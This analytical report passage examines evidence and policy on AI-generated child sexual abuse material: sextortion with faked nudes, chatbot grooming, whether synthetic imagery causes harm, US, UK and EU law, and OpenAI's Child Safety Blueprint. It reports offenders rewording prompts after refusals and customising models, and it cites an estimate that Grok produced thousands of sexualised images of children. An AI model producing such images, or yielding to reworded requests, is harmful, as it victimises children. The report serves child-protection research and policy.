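Boys make up a larger share of victims in the surveys than in the hotline data. Girls appear in nearly all the AI images that IWF staff assess, but in the 2025 survey 5% of boys and 2% of girls said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. These percentages rest on a couple of dozen teenagers, so they do not establish that boys are at greater risk. In the 2024 survey, though, boys aged 13 and 14 were one of the two groups most often affected, at 10%, along with women aged 18 to 20. The IWF's analysts mostly see what people with a sexual interest in children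 post online. Images made for bullying or blackmail seldom end up in the same places, and blackmailers in particular target boys.

### Sextortion with faked images

In financial sextortion, an offender usually poses as someone the child's age, suggests exchanging nude pictures, and demands money as soon as the child sends one. The child is often a teenage boy. Because the scheme relies on the child sending a picture, prevention advice has concentrated on not sending one.

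AI weakens the protection children get from refusing to send nudes. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused and the offender made a fake nude from other pictures, then used it to demand real ones. IWF analysts have warned that offenders can fake explicit images of young people who have shared nothing sexual. A skilled person could have faked a photograph for blackmail 20 years ago, but an offender who contacts hundreds of children can now threaten those who refuse with almost no extra work.

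No one knows how often offenders do this. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 80,000 reports concerning sextortion. Reports of financial sextortion averaged 137 a day, or about 50,000 over the year, 37% more than in 2024. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have taken their own lives after becoming victims of financial sextortion. These figures do not separate faked images from real ones. The increase cannot be attributed to AI, because the older method works without it and the REPORT Act widened what companies must report.

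In the UK, IWF analysts confirmed criminal imagery in 1,175 Report Remove reports in 2025 and tagged 394 of those (34%) as sextortion. Boys made 98% of the sextortion reports. Analysts base the tag mainly on what the child writes, so they miss cases in which the child doesn't mention a threat. Sextortion reports in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for all of 2025, and boys made 95% of the 2026 reports, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

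Of the same 1,175 reports, 221 contained imagery that the child believed to be faked. The IWF hasn't published how many of those 221 were also sextortion reports, so faked images may have played a part in anywhere from none to 56% of the sextortion reports. Staff already record both facts for each report, so the IWF could publish the overlap without collecting new data. That would be the best figure available on AI's role in sextortion.

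Survey evidence has the same gap. In a Thorn survey, 4% of Americans aged 9 to 17, and 6% of teenagers, said someone had threatened to show a sexual image of them to make them do something. The question defined a sexual image as a picture or video "(real or fake)", so threats involving fake images can't be counted separately. A follow-up question on whether the child had ever sent the offender a real image would separate most cases.

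Among the roughly 40 children in the survey who had been threatened, 36% said the offender wanted more sexual pictures or videos, and only 16% mentioned money. By contrast, financial cases make up well over half of NCMEC's sextortion reports, if the 80,000 reports include the 50,000 financial ones. The survey sample is tiny, but a boy blackmailed for money by a stranger may be more likely to seek help than a child under pressure from someone they know. If so, hotline data on sextortion, with or without AI, overrepresent financial cases.

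### Chatbots

Chatbots are involved in child exploitation in several ways, and the data on them is the weakest of all. Some users role-play the sexual abuse of an imaginary child with a chatbot. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has found services on the open web that encourage this, some of which also displayed AI-generated abuse images. The IWF can count those images and have them removed, as with any other CSAM, but its analysts can't find the conversations unless someone publishes them.

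NCMEC's closest category, which covers other uses of AI such as chat-based exploitation, had just over 3,000 reports in 2025. That figure can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are, because the category includes other kinds of misuse and some chat cases may be among the reports that don't show how AI was used. Text-only cases may also never reach NCMEC, especially those from small services built for this purpose, which have little reason to report their own customers.

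Grooming has a direct victim, unlike text about an imaginary child. An offender can use AI to write messages or, as NCMEC warns, to set up fake social media accounts for approaching children. Offenders could already do both without AI, so it mainly saves them time, though it may also help those who write badly or don't speak the child's language. No published count shows how many groomers use it. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, but the change in reporting law also affected that number. A child who receives a message usually can't tell whether software wrote it. The company whose chatbot wrote the message is better able to notice, but only if it checks.

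Some children also have sexual conversations with chatbots. Thorn found that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot or companion, and that 11% of those users, or about 7% of all the children surveyed, had had "flirty, romantic, or sexual conversations" with one. That category includes both a 17-year-old's joking flirtation and explicit role-play involving a ten-year-old, so the 7% is not a rate of harm. But it shows that a company's safeguards have to cover children who use chatbots, as well as adults who want to abuse children.

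Far more of the children had gone to a chatbot for help. Of those who had used one, 31% had asked for support about something scary or confusing that had happened to them, and 29% about something that had happened to someone else. Thorn didn't ask how many of these conversations concerned sexual images or threats, but some probably did. A child who is too ashamed to tell a parent about abuse may tell a chatbot first.

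## Does imagery of children who do not exist do harm?

The IWF's 8,029 items for 2025 include both altered pictures of real children and wholly synthetic imagery, but the total does not show how many there are of each. If synthetic imagery were harmless, a reader could discount that part of the total. The whole total matters if synthetic imagery leads people to abuse children or keeps police from finding children who are being abused.

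Almost nobody has studied this question directly. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, a review by the Australian Institute of Criminology, found 33 empirical studies from January 2010 to March 2024, all on how AI could help detect or investigate abuse and none on how offenders use it. Both sides of the argument therefore rely mostly on older research about photographs of abuse, legal pornography and drawings.

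### The case for substitution

Some members of the public call AI-generated child sexual abuse material victimless or hope it will keep offenders away from real children. The Critic's *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime*, by a researcher of such material, quotes viewers of a 2023 BBC interview who expressed these views.

The philosophers Moen and Sterri (2018) argue in *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* that sexual abuse is wrong because it exposes children to a high risk of serious harm, and that making a computer-generated picture of an imaginary child exposes no child to that risk. They also argue that people who are sexually attracted to children did not choose the attraction and cannot simply decide to lose it. They conclude that if some of these people use such pictures instead of abusing a child, fewer children suffer, and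 a ban could make things worse.

Moen and Sterri conclude that sexual imagery of children who do not exist should arguably be legal in some form, but not sold over the counter. They suggest that people could get access by registering with a psychiatrist, but worry that many would be too afraid to register.

The evidence for the claim that substitutes prevent abuse predates today's image generators. In an internet survey by David Riegel, 84% of respondents said that erotic material about children was a useful substitute for sexual contact. For six years, Jerome Endrass and colleagues followed people charged with possessing CSAM. They concluded that viewing it was not, on its own, a risk factor for physical abuse among those with no earlier offence of that kind. Milton Diamond and colleagues found that rape and child sexual abuse fell in the Czech Republic after it lifted its ban on pornography,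 including CSAM, in 1989.

These studies cannot support the "clear tendency" towards less abuse that Moen and Sterri see where substitutes are available. Riegel's respondents were judging their own behaviour and had good reason to judge it favourably. Endrass's result suggests that viewing may not increase the risk for one group, but it does not show that viewing reduces it. The Czech change also applied to adult pornography, and it coincided with the end of communist rule, which altered policing and much else. Moen and Sterri accept that the national correlations may not be causal. They also say they know of no study showing the opposite correlation, but their footnote cites Norwegian research that linked the spread of broadband to more sexual violence, including child sexual abuse.

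Substitution could also work through the market, if buyers of abuse photographs switched to synthetic images and offenders had less reason to produce more photographs. Global Initiative's *Abuse at scale* argues that the opposite is more likely, because synthetic material may attract new customers to groups that profit from both kinds. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect. IWF analysts often find AI-generated CSAM posted alongside photographs, so it has evidently not replaced them in those places. The IWF's overall caseload also grew in 2025, but AI items were too small a share for any substitution to show.

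Even if substitution works for some users of CSAM, it may not work for all of them. *Identity under threat* cites studies in which the share of users with a paedophilic interest ranges from 49% to 85%. Other users describe curiosity, compulsive sexual behaviour or an attraction to what is forbidden. Moen and Sterri's argument concerns people with a lasting preference who need some outlet. It applies much less to someone who might never have looked at such material if it had been harder to find.

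### Real abuse images in the training data

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, by Caoilte Ó Ciardha, John Buckley and Rebecca Portnoff, gives the fullest reply to the claim that such imagery is harmless. It lists seven harms, drawing on existing research, charity reports and news stories, and presents no new data. Portnoff works for Thorn and Buckley once led child safety at Google, though both wrote in a personal capacity.

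Several of their seven harms, including faked images of classmates and survivors, involve identifiable children. These harms are good reasons to reject the claim that AI-generated CSAM in general is harmless, but not the narrower claim of Moen and Sterri, who defend only material that depicts no real child.

The training data is a more direct problem for the claim that this imagery is victimless. A 2023 audit by the Stanford researcher David Thiel found links to CSAM in a widely used collection of five billion captioned images, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that early versions of a popular image generator were trained on data that included at least some illegal material. The collection's publishers later released a cleaned version, but people can still use models trained before then. Offenders also customise models with abuse images. A picture of an imaginary child from such a model may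 therefore depend on photographs of children who were abused.

This reply is the best documented, because auditors can inspect a public collection and analysts have seen the customised models. Mithani (2025) writes in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that "many" AI-generated abuse images come from openly available models with such training data. Nobody has published a percentage, and one would be hard to calculate because a finished image may not show which model made it.

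This objection applies only to models trained on abuse images, and an image generator does not need them because it can combine what it has learned from lawful pictures of children and of adults. If a developer removed every abuse image from the training data, the objection would no longer apply to that developer's model, but the objections about users and police still would. For the material now in circulation, it is a strong reason not to assume that an imaginary child means no victim.

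### Does viewing it lead to abuse?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) makes a stronger claim about harm in the summary of its 2026 report on AI-generated CSAM than in the main text. The summary says that such material increases the risk of contact offending, meaning physical sexual abuse of a child. The main text says only that it "may increase the risk of escalation", and cites Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who had no data on people who use AI material. The IWF also says that no evidence supports AI-generated CSAM as a way of reducing harm. That is fair if it means direct evidence, but no one has directly measured an increase in abuse either.

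Research on people convicted over older kinds of CSAM gives a mixed answer. *Pathways to onset of contact child sexual abuse* (Wolbers, Wrightson-Hester and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of how adults came to commit their first contact offence. Only two specifically examined whether CSAM offending led to contact offending. In one, a 20-year study of 255 CSAM offenders, ten men (4%) had a later contact offence on record. In the other, based on interviews, some offenders said that continual exposure to CSAM had distorted their thinking and reduced their guilt before they first abused a child.

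The ten men come from *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant* (Babchishin, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which also examined the order of offences among the 85 men with two distinct sexual offences. Of these, 40 had committed a CSAM offence followed by another, 35 had moved from a contact offence to a CSAM offence, and only ten had moved from CSAM to a contact offence, the path that people usually fear. Those ten make up 12% of this group and 4% of the full sample, which explains why both percentages appear in discussions of the subject.

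Official records miss much abuse. If they captured one in five of the men who later committed a contact offence, the true figure would be about 20%, not 4%. The recorded order of offences can also be wrong, because a man whose first recorded offence involves CSAM may already have abused a child undetected. Being caught may also change what people do next, so the 4% figure is weak evidence about users whom police have never detected.

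Some of those users have answered anonymous surveys. The Internet Watch Foundation cites two by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation. In the first, from 2021, 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought direct contact with children after viewing CSAM, and 44% said that viewing it had made them think about doing so. In the second, published in 2022, 58% of 1,546 respondents said they at least occasionally feared that their viewing could lead to sexual acts against a child, and 10% said they sought contact with children online at least weekly after viewing CSAM or other illegal violent material.

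These figures are alarming, but they don't contradict the 4%. Seeking contact, which may mean sending a message, is much more common than a recorded physical offence, and people may admit in a survey to acts that never reached court. The IWF says the results demonstrate "a clear link" between viewing, desensitisation and lower inhibition, but the surveys cannot show that viewing was the cause. A strong sexual interest in children could lead someone both to view CSAM and to approach a child, so the two would be correlated even if viewing had no effect. The same limitation applies to the association Ó Ciardha and colleagues report in the second survey between frequent viewing, more extreme material and seeking contact.

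Newer studies have similar limits. *Crossing the Line* (de Roos and Willkomm, 2026) surveyed 228 men about whether their use of pornography had moved towards more extreme content. The men were surveyed only once, so the results depend on memory and cannot separate cause from effect. In *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, an interview study from the same year, offenders commonly described losing interest in legal pornography and seeking out more extreme material. Because the study interviewed only offenders, it cannot show how many other men had the same habits but stopped before offending.

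Research on cartoons and other computer-made imagery addresses the question more directly, but the evidence is even thinner. In *Psychological perspectives of virtual child sexual abuse material*, Christensen, Moritz and Pearson (2021) draw on theories about CSAM offenders to argue that users may build up a tolerance and move on to real material. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* draws on newspaper coverage in which the director of a survivors' centre and a prosecutor warned of escalation, and one offender feared that he would escalate. The US Supreme Court called the causal link between virtual material and harm "contingent and indirect" (recounted in Malamuth and Huppin, 2007), and later research has not established a much more direct one.

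The evidence is consistent with AI material making some people more dangerous, having little effect on many, and perhaps giving a few an outlet, but it is not enough to determine which effect is larger. Ó Ciardha and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who says the material is harmless, which seems right because a mistake would harm children. They also leave room for research into carefully controlled synthetic material for some people, provided that it neither depicts real children nor builds on images of them. This is fairly close to Moen and Sterri's idea of regulated access. The two sides disagree more about the evidence needed before trying it, and both positions offer little support for the uncontrolled material that people now make on private computers.

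### Normalisation and grooming

A person may also come to see abuse as acceptable because the material is everywhere, or because the people who share it treat it as harmless. Ó Ciardha and colleagues base this concern on earlier research, which found that CSAM users more often play down the harm than openly endorse abuse. "No real child was involved" is an easy way to play down the harm, and online groups can reinforce that excuse.

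The direct evidence is limited. The IWF has seen forum users discuss AI images as a way of drawing others towards photographic CSAM, which shows what some offenders intend but not whether it works. In a UK survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 40% of adults thought AI-generated CSAM was legal or weren't sure. The survey measured knowledge of the law, and many of those adults may still find the material abhorrent. Testing for normalisation would require repeated surveys of attitudes to abuse, ideally comparing people who had encountered such material with similar people who had not.

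The evidence that offenders use AI images for grooming is mainly testimony. ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* reports that law enforcement officials say offenders can use AI images to groom children. This is plausible, but the article does not say how often it happens or whether the images show imaginary children. The better-documented cases involve pictures of the victim. For example, AlgorithmWatch's *In Small Towns Across France, Victims Face an Uphill Battle for Justice* describes a blackmailer who threatened a girl with AI-generated images of herself and forced her into sexual exploitation. Her case is strong evidence that AI fakes of real children do harm, but it has little bearing on wholly synthetic pictures.

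### The effect on police work

Synthetic imagery could harm real children by hindering police, even if it never influenced any viewer. Officers might search for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real child in danger as AI-made.

Identifying victims is slow, and officers in IBTimes UK's *UK Paedophile Unit Warns AI Could Turn Ordinary Family Photos* describe looking past the abuse for small details that might show where a child is. Such details may lead nowhere if the picture is synthetic. AI may also have removed or obscured useful details in altered photographs, according to Ó Ciardha and colleagues.

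Police and hotline staff have warned for years that AI-generated imagery could make it harder to find and help real children. In 2024 Business Standard reported officials' fears that investigators would waste time trying to find children who don't exist. An IWF analyst feared that hundreds of new images could overwhelm hotlines and police, who would not always know whether a real child needed help (The Nightly, *Online safety watchdog warns sophisticated AI-generated child sexual abuse material proliferating*). Europol, the EU's police agency, said in 2025 that the growing realism of AI material posed "significant challenges" in identifying real victims (Good Morning America, *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*).

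These people know the work well and their concern is reasonable, but so far the evidence for it is their testimony. No police force or agency appears to have published how many investigations AI imagery has delayed or misdirected, how many hours officers have lost, or how many real children they have mistaken for synthetic ones.

The available figures don't measure how much AI-generated material delays the identification of real children. *Politiet ser en økning av KI-generert overgrepsmateriale* (Løndal and Edvardsen, 2026) reports that Norway's national criminal police had found more AI-generated abuse material by mid-October 2026 than in all of 2025, but this measures only volume. Identity Week's *Europol taskforce identifies 12 children of child sexual exploitation* reports that Europol's victim identification taskforce tentatively identified 12 children in 2026 and passed 204 leads to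 national authorities. Those results don't show how many more children the taskforce might have found without AI material. A 2024 survey cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues found that 56% of law enforcement professionals had encountered nudify tools used on minors, but those cases involve real children.

Operation Cumberland, a Europol-backed investigation into a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM, led to 25 arrests. BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports 33 house searches and 173 seized devices. The operation took up police time, but officers knew the material was AI-generated, so it is not an example of police mistakenly searching for a real victim. Europol singled out the lack of national laws on such material as the difficulty.

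There is some evidence that AI-generated material has not overwhelmed mainstream services, contrary to earlier forecasts. In 2024, Stanford researchers warned that it could overwhelm the CyberTipline, according to NCJA's *Tip line overwhelmed by AI generated child abuse material*. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's later *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* drew on interviews with 52 people, including frontline platform staff who believed the prevalence on their services was still low. The staff could have missed convincing fakes, though, because their companies did not systematically try to identify AI material.

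Even if synthetic images make up a small share of files, they could take up a larger share of police time. Suppose that 1% of the unfamiliar images a unit investigates are synthetic, and that officers spend ten times as long on each of them as on a photograph because the search never ends in an identification. Synthetic images would then take up about 9% of the unit's time. If officers recognised them quickly, they would take up very little. Police could measure this by recording the hours they spend on each image that later proves to be synthetic.

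Synthetic imagery may also help guilty people in court. The Internet Watch Foundation warns of a "deepfake defence", in which a defendant claims that a genuine recording of abuse is AI-made. It says that such arguments are limited in this field so far, and that the risk is greatest where the law treats synthetic material more leniently. This is a serious practical problem for Moen and Sterri's proposal. If a country allowed some people to possess synthetic images, its police would need a reliable way to tell them from photographs of abuse, and IWF analysts often can't do that by eye.

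## Would OpenAI's proposals improve the evidence and protect children?

OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint would make companies' reports more useful to police, and its safeguards would stop some people who try to misuse mainstream AI services. It would do less to improve the evidence, because none of its recommendations would produce a count of AI-generated CSAM. Grouping reports by user, as OpenAI suggests, would also lower the published totals even if abuse stayed the same.

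OpenAI released the blueprint on 8 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). OpenAI credits feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and the Attorney General Alliance, a group of state attorneys general, companies and non-profits. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, who co-chair the alliance's AI task force, welcomed the blueprint in its foreword. Their praise is not an outside review, because OpenAI is an industry co-chair of the same task force.

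The blueprint covers state law, companies' reports to the CyberTipline, and safeguards built into AI systems. Legislatures would have to enact the legal proposals. The rest are voluntary best practices for companies.

### What the state laws cover

OpenAI wants every state to ban making, distributing or possessing AI-generated and digitally altered CSAM, and cites a count of 45 states that had such laws by August 2025. Most later counts are lower. MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, counted 28 states that had banned the creation of AI-generated CSAM by January 2026, according to Davis (2026) in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from August 2026, gives at least 30 states that had amended their child pornography laws to cover AI content expressly. Ballotpedia's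 *Deepfake policy in the United States* gives 46 for January 2026, but that figure is for laws on creating or distributing certain deepfakes.

The counts differ because the trackers use different definitions, not because states have been repealing these laws. Some of the laws are much older than today's image generators. Missouri banned computer-generated child pornography in 2006 and Wyoming in 2007, for example, so a count of laws on "computer-edited" material may include statutes that a count of AI bans leaves out. The later counts therefore can't show whether any of the five remaining states has acted since August 2025.

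The wording of the laws matters more than their number. Alabama and Arkansas require an image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real child, while California's law covers AI-generated data depicting what "appears to be" a person under 18. North Carolina's applies only if a reasonable person would believe that the image shows an identifiable individual. An obviously artificial picture could therefore be illegal in one state and fall outside the AI provisions of another, though both would count as having AI laws. Many states now apply their CSAM laws whether or not anyone used a real child to make the image, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, but the US Constitution limits how far they can go.

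### The constitutional limit

In 1982, the US Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover child pornography, because making it harms real children. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Court struck down a federal ban on imagery that only appeared to show children, because the reasoning of *Ferber* did not apply to images made without a real child.

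Prosecutors can still use obscenity law against wholly synthetic imagery. Roughly, material is obscene if it appeals to a sexual interest, is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, even if the people shown are imaginary. In the case reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a federal appeals court rejected a man's argument that he could not be guilty of receiving obscene cartoon images because they showed no real children.

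But obscenity law has its own exception. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material at home. *United States v. Anderegg* recently tested whether that protection extends to AI-generated images of children. Prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using AI to produce thousands of obscene images of imaginary children, possessing them, and sending some to a real minor. Meta had reported his Instagram messages to the CyberTipline.

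On 25 August 2026, three appeals judges unanimously upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. The judges found that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* had already rejected every justification the government offered, Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reports. The appeal did not concern the charges of producing and distributing the images.

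The table shows where this leaves federal law.

| Material | Making or distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM showing a real, identifiable child, including altered pictures | Crime | Crime |
| Obscene imagery of a child who does not exist | Crime | Protected, according to the *Anderegg* ruling |
| Imagery of a child who does not exist that is not obscene | Protected | Protected |

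The ruling leaves a smaller gap in practice than it may seem to, because people who have synthetic images at home have usually made them or received them from someone, and both remain crimes if the images are obscene. The protection also seems to apply only inside the home. The National Association of Attorneys General describes a Florida case from January 2026 in which a judge refused to extend it to a phone the defendant had with him at a diner.

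The ruling still makes prosecution harder, because possession is usually easier to prove than production or receipt. It also makes the "deepfake defence" more attractive. Two of the three judges added an opinion asking the Supreme Court for new guidance now that AI images can be almost impossible to tell from photographs. PACT, a child-protection group, wants the Court to revisit its 2002 decision, partly because image generators learn from existing pictures.

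OpenAI published its blueprint four months before the appeal ruling, but the document does not mention *Ashcroft*, which was already 24 years old. The First Amendment also binds states, so if a state followed the recommendation literally and banned possession of all AI-generated CSAM, courts might refuse to apply the ban to some wholly synthetic imagery. The proposal is legally much stronger for altered pictures of real children, such as the output of nudify apps.

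British law has no equivalent limit. Anyone in the UK who possesses a realistic AI-generated abuse image, at home or elsewhere, commits an offence. The title of Gullon-Scott's (2026) *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* refers to this contrast.

### Attempts made by prompt

OpenAI also wants states to make clear that attempting to create CSAM is a crime even if the software refuses. Otherwise a safeguard that protects the public could also protect the offender from prosecution, because a blocked request produces no illegal image. NCMEC counted 30,000 reports in 2025 of users attempting to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt, so the proposal would apply to many existing reports.

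Intent would be easiest to prove if the user had uploaded a photograph of a real child with an explicit request, or had reworded the same request many times after refusals. A single ambiguous sentence is much weaker evidence. Requests for material depicting wholly imaginary children raise another difficulty, because courts normally decide whether material is obscene by looking at it, and a refused request produces none.

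OpenAI does not say how the law should treat children who make such attempts, some of whom don't know they are breaking the law. A 14-year-old who uploads a classmate's picture and gets a refusal would presumably be guilty of an attempt under the proposed laws. States could send such cases to schools or youth services instead of criminal courts, but they would need to write that into the law.

Clearer attempt laws would probably also change the statistics. If companies knew that asking for an illegal image was a crime even when their AI refused, they would have more reason to report those requests. AI-related reports could then rise even as AI services produced fewer illegal images.

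### A safe harbour for safety work

Developers test AI systems by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that they can fix its weaknesses. In the United States, a tester who got a model to produce an illegal image while testing for CSAM could be committing a crime, because federal law has no exemption for research.

OpenAI therefore asks states for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they act in good faith. It would cover detecting and reporting abuse, preserving evidence, developing protective technology, and safety research including red-teaming. OpenAI also asks federal policymakers for clear protections for testing with images, in cooperation with the Department of Justice. The federal request matters more for testing, because a state safe harbour would not stop federal prosecutors from bringing charges.

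OpenAI has an interest in this proposal because it develops image generators and would be among the companies a safe harbour protected. The blueprint refers to "unintended liability" without specifying whether that means criminal charges, lawsuits by victims or both. A broad safe harbour could help a company defend itself against a victim who argued that its detection was inadequate.

OpenAI proposes to exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct, which would limit this risk. But some of the testing that OpenAI wants to protect is unlawful now, so a statute would have to state exactly which tests become legal.

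The case for legal testing is good, because nobody outside the companies knows how often their models comply with requests for abuse imagery. The National Association of Attorneys General points to a possible precedent in computer security, where the Department of Justice has a policy of not charging people who break into systems for good-faith research. The UK has chosen a more controlled approach. According to the government's May factsheet, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers the power to permit particular organisations to possess AI models built for making CSAM, for purposes such as testing.

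The British approach seems safer because a minister can choose the testers and presumably attach conditions. An American version could also require testers to publish how often each model failed, without publishing their methods. OpenAI's proposal doesn't require this, so it could make products safer without giving the public any new evidence.

### Laws on the AI models themselves

OpenAI's legal proposals concern users who make or seek illegal images. They don't include a ban on AI models that offenders have customised to make such images. Britain and the European Union have both passed laws on such models, though the laws work differently.

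The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which can be a program, file or online service made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and company directors can be personally liable if they consented to the offence. People have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that what they had was an image-generator.

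According to the government's factsheet, offenders also sell the models they customise. The IWF found one webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. That is a minimum for the number of survivors affected, and the true total could be much higher. The offence "will not criminalise AI developers", according to the factsheet. A company whose general-purpose model produces CSAM because of poor safeguards has probably not made or adapted it for that purpose.

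The offence was not in force when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law, and on 25 August the Act's official text still marked it as awaiting a start date. *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police by the law firm DWF, explains that ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. A related offence covers nudify tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced police guidance on it in October.

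EU law puts more responsibility on companies. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the deal covers systems marketed for that purpose and those marketed "without reasonable safety measures" against it. The developer of a general-purpose system with weak safeguards could therefore break the law without intending anyone to make such images.

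The digital omnibus was adopted on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the bans apply from 2 December, so regulators have had no time to show what they consider "reasonable".

| Law | What it targets | Status |
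|---|---|---|
| UK, abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying tools built or adapted to make CSAM | Passed, but not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| UK, nudify tools | Tools for making fake intimate images | Passed, with police guidance from 15 October 2026 |
| EU, AI Act | AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery | Bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Texas | Using a child's image with intent to train AI to produce CSAM | Passed |
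| Wyoming | Developing AI systems designed to produce CSAM | Passed |

The British offence works better against someone with a customised model on a private computer, because possessing the model is enough for a conviction, while the EU ban works better against a company that releases a product carelessly. A country that wanted to cover both would need both kinds of law. In autumn 2026, after the EU had adopted the ban, the IWF was still urging it to do more.

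CHILD USA, a US non-profit, has examined whether developers and holders of training data should be liable as well as users. OpenAI does not address this question in the blueprint, and it would have more to lose from such liability than from laws against its users.

### Better reports

OpenAI's reporting standards are the most useful part of the blueprint for police. A good report would identify the suspect's account and location, describe the material, and state when the events happened. It would include the file, any prompt, and technical identifiers such as hashes. Reports about grooming would include enough of the conversation to make its meaning clear. Many reports in 2025 lacked a usable location or enough information about the user, and these details would fix those faults.

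OpenAI also recommends that a person check what automated tools flag before a company reports it. This check alone would have stopped almost all of Amazon's million false reports.

The proposed AI labels would achieve less. Companies would classify material as confirmed or highly likely to be AI-generated, suspected, or unknown. These labels describe how a file was made, but the confusion in the American figures is mostly about what role AI played in the case.

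| What happened | Likely label | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| A user made an abuse image with the company's own tool | Confirmed | Produced the image |
| A user uploaded an old abuse photograph to a chatbot | Unknown | Received the upload |
| A user typed a request that the service refused | Unclear, as there is no file | Refused |
| A company found an old photograph in its training data | Unknown | Nothing |
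| A social network found a synthetic image in an account | Suspected or unknown | Produced the image, perhaps elsewhere |

The labels would not distinguish an old photograph in training data from one uploaded to a chatbot. They could not have revealed where Amazon's files came from. A separate field for the role of AI, with one option for each row of the table, would help much more. The proposal to include prompts would help too, because a prompt often shows what the user was trying to do.

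OpenAI's scheme also lacks a label for a photograph that a company knows to be real. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, in 2024 Google reported more than 600 instances of users uploading apparent CSAM to its AI products, which it had detected by hash matching. If an upload matches a photograph that analysts assessed long before image generators existed, the company can be confident that AI did not make it. Labeling it "unknown" would discard that information, and police need to know which pictures show a real child.

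Companies might not use the labels much, since they seldom use the existing flag for AI-generated files. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks them to classify material "where feasible", and a social network would probably choose "unknown" nearly every time.

### Smaller totals, and a new British count

OpenAI recommends that companies bundle reports by user or incident instead of sending a separate report for each file. An officer would then see a suspect's activity in one place, and NCMEC would have fewer duplicates to sort.

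Bundling could greatly reduce the number of reports. If the 28,255 users in xAI's resubmitted reports account for all of its 135,000 reports in 2025, filing one report per user would have lowered the total by 79%, with the same number of offenders and the same material. A news story could easily present the drop as a success for xAI's safeguards.

A count of users would in some ways be better than a count of reports, because it is closer to the number of people offending. But it would not be comparable with earlier totals. The CyberTipline's total has already fallen from about 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025, and wider bundling would make any further fall hard to interpret. NCMEC could solve most of this problem by publishing reports, users and files separately, and by giving at least one year's figures under both the old and new practices, but OpenAI does not propose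 this.

New British rules will increase the number of reports. According to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*, certain services where users share content must now register with the National Crime Agency and report any detected but unreported child sexual exploitation and abuse content. The first annual total will be much higher than zero, and the next will probably be higher still as more companies register and improve their systems, but neither increase would show that abuse had grown.

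No one could safely add the British total to the American one, either. If "unreported" excludes cases a company has already sent to NCMEC, the British figures will leave out much of what happens to British children on American services. If companies report some cases to both bodies, a combined total would count them twice. The National Crime Agency could prevent much confusion by publishing the overlap, starting in the first year.

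IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the regulator Ofcom has proposed stricter requirements for tackling CSAM, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue. Statisticians will need to know when each large service changed its methods in response.

### What safeguards can stop

OpenAI recommends several layers of protection for AI systems. A system should refuse illegal requests, recognise people who keep rewording them, and slow down or restrict suspicious users. Staff should review serious cases.

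A company can apply these measures to everything that passes through its servers. Grok shows how much they matter. The National Association of Attorneys General cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, or roughly 2,100 a day. The association calls all 23,000 CSAM, but the title of the group's publication uses the looser term "sexualized images". Even if only a tenth were illegal, one company's weak safeguards would have allowed more than 200 illegal images a day.

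Safeguards at one company do not affect models that people run privately, images already in circulation, or businesses that want to produce such images. In a lawsuit filed in New Jersey in October 2025, a 16-year-old girl alleges that classmates used a nudify app to turn her Instagram photographs into CSAM. She also alleges that the app's developer runs ten similar services and deliberately offers them without safeguards. If the allegations are true, a list of best practices would not have changed that company's behaviour.

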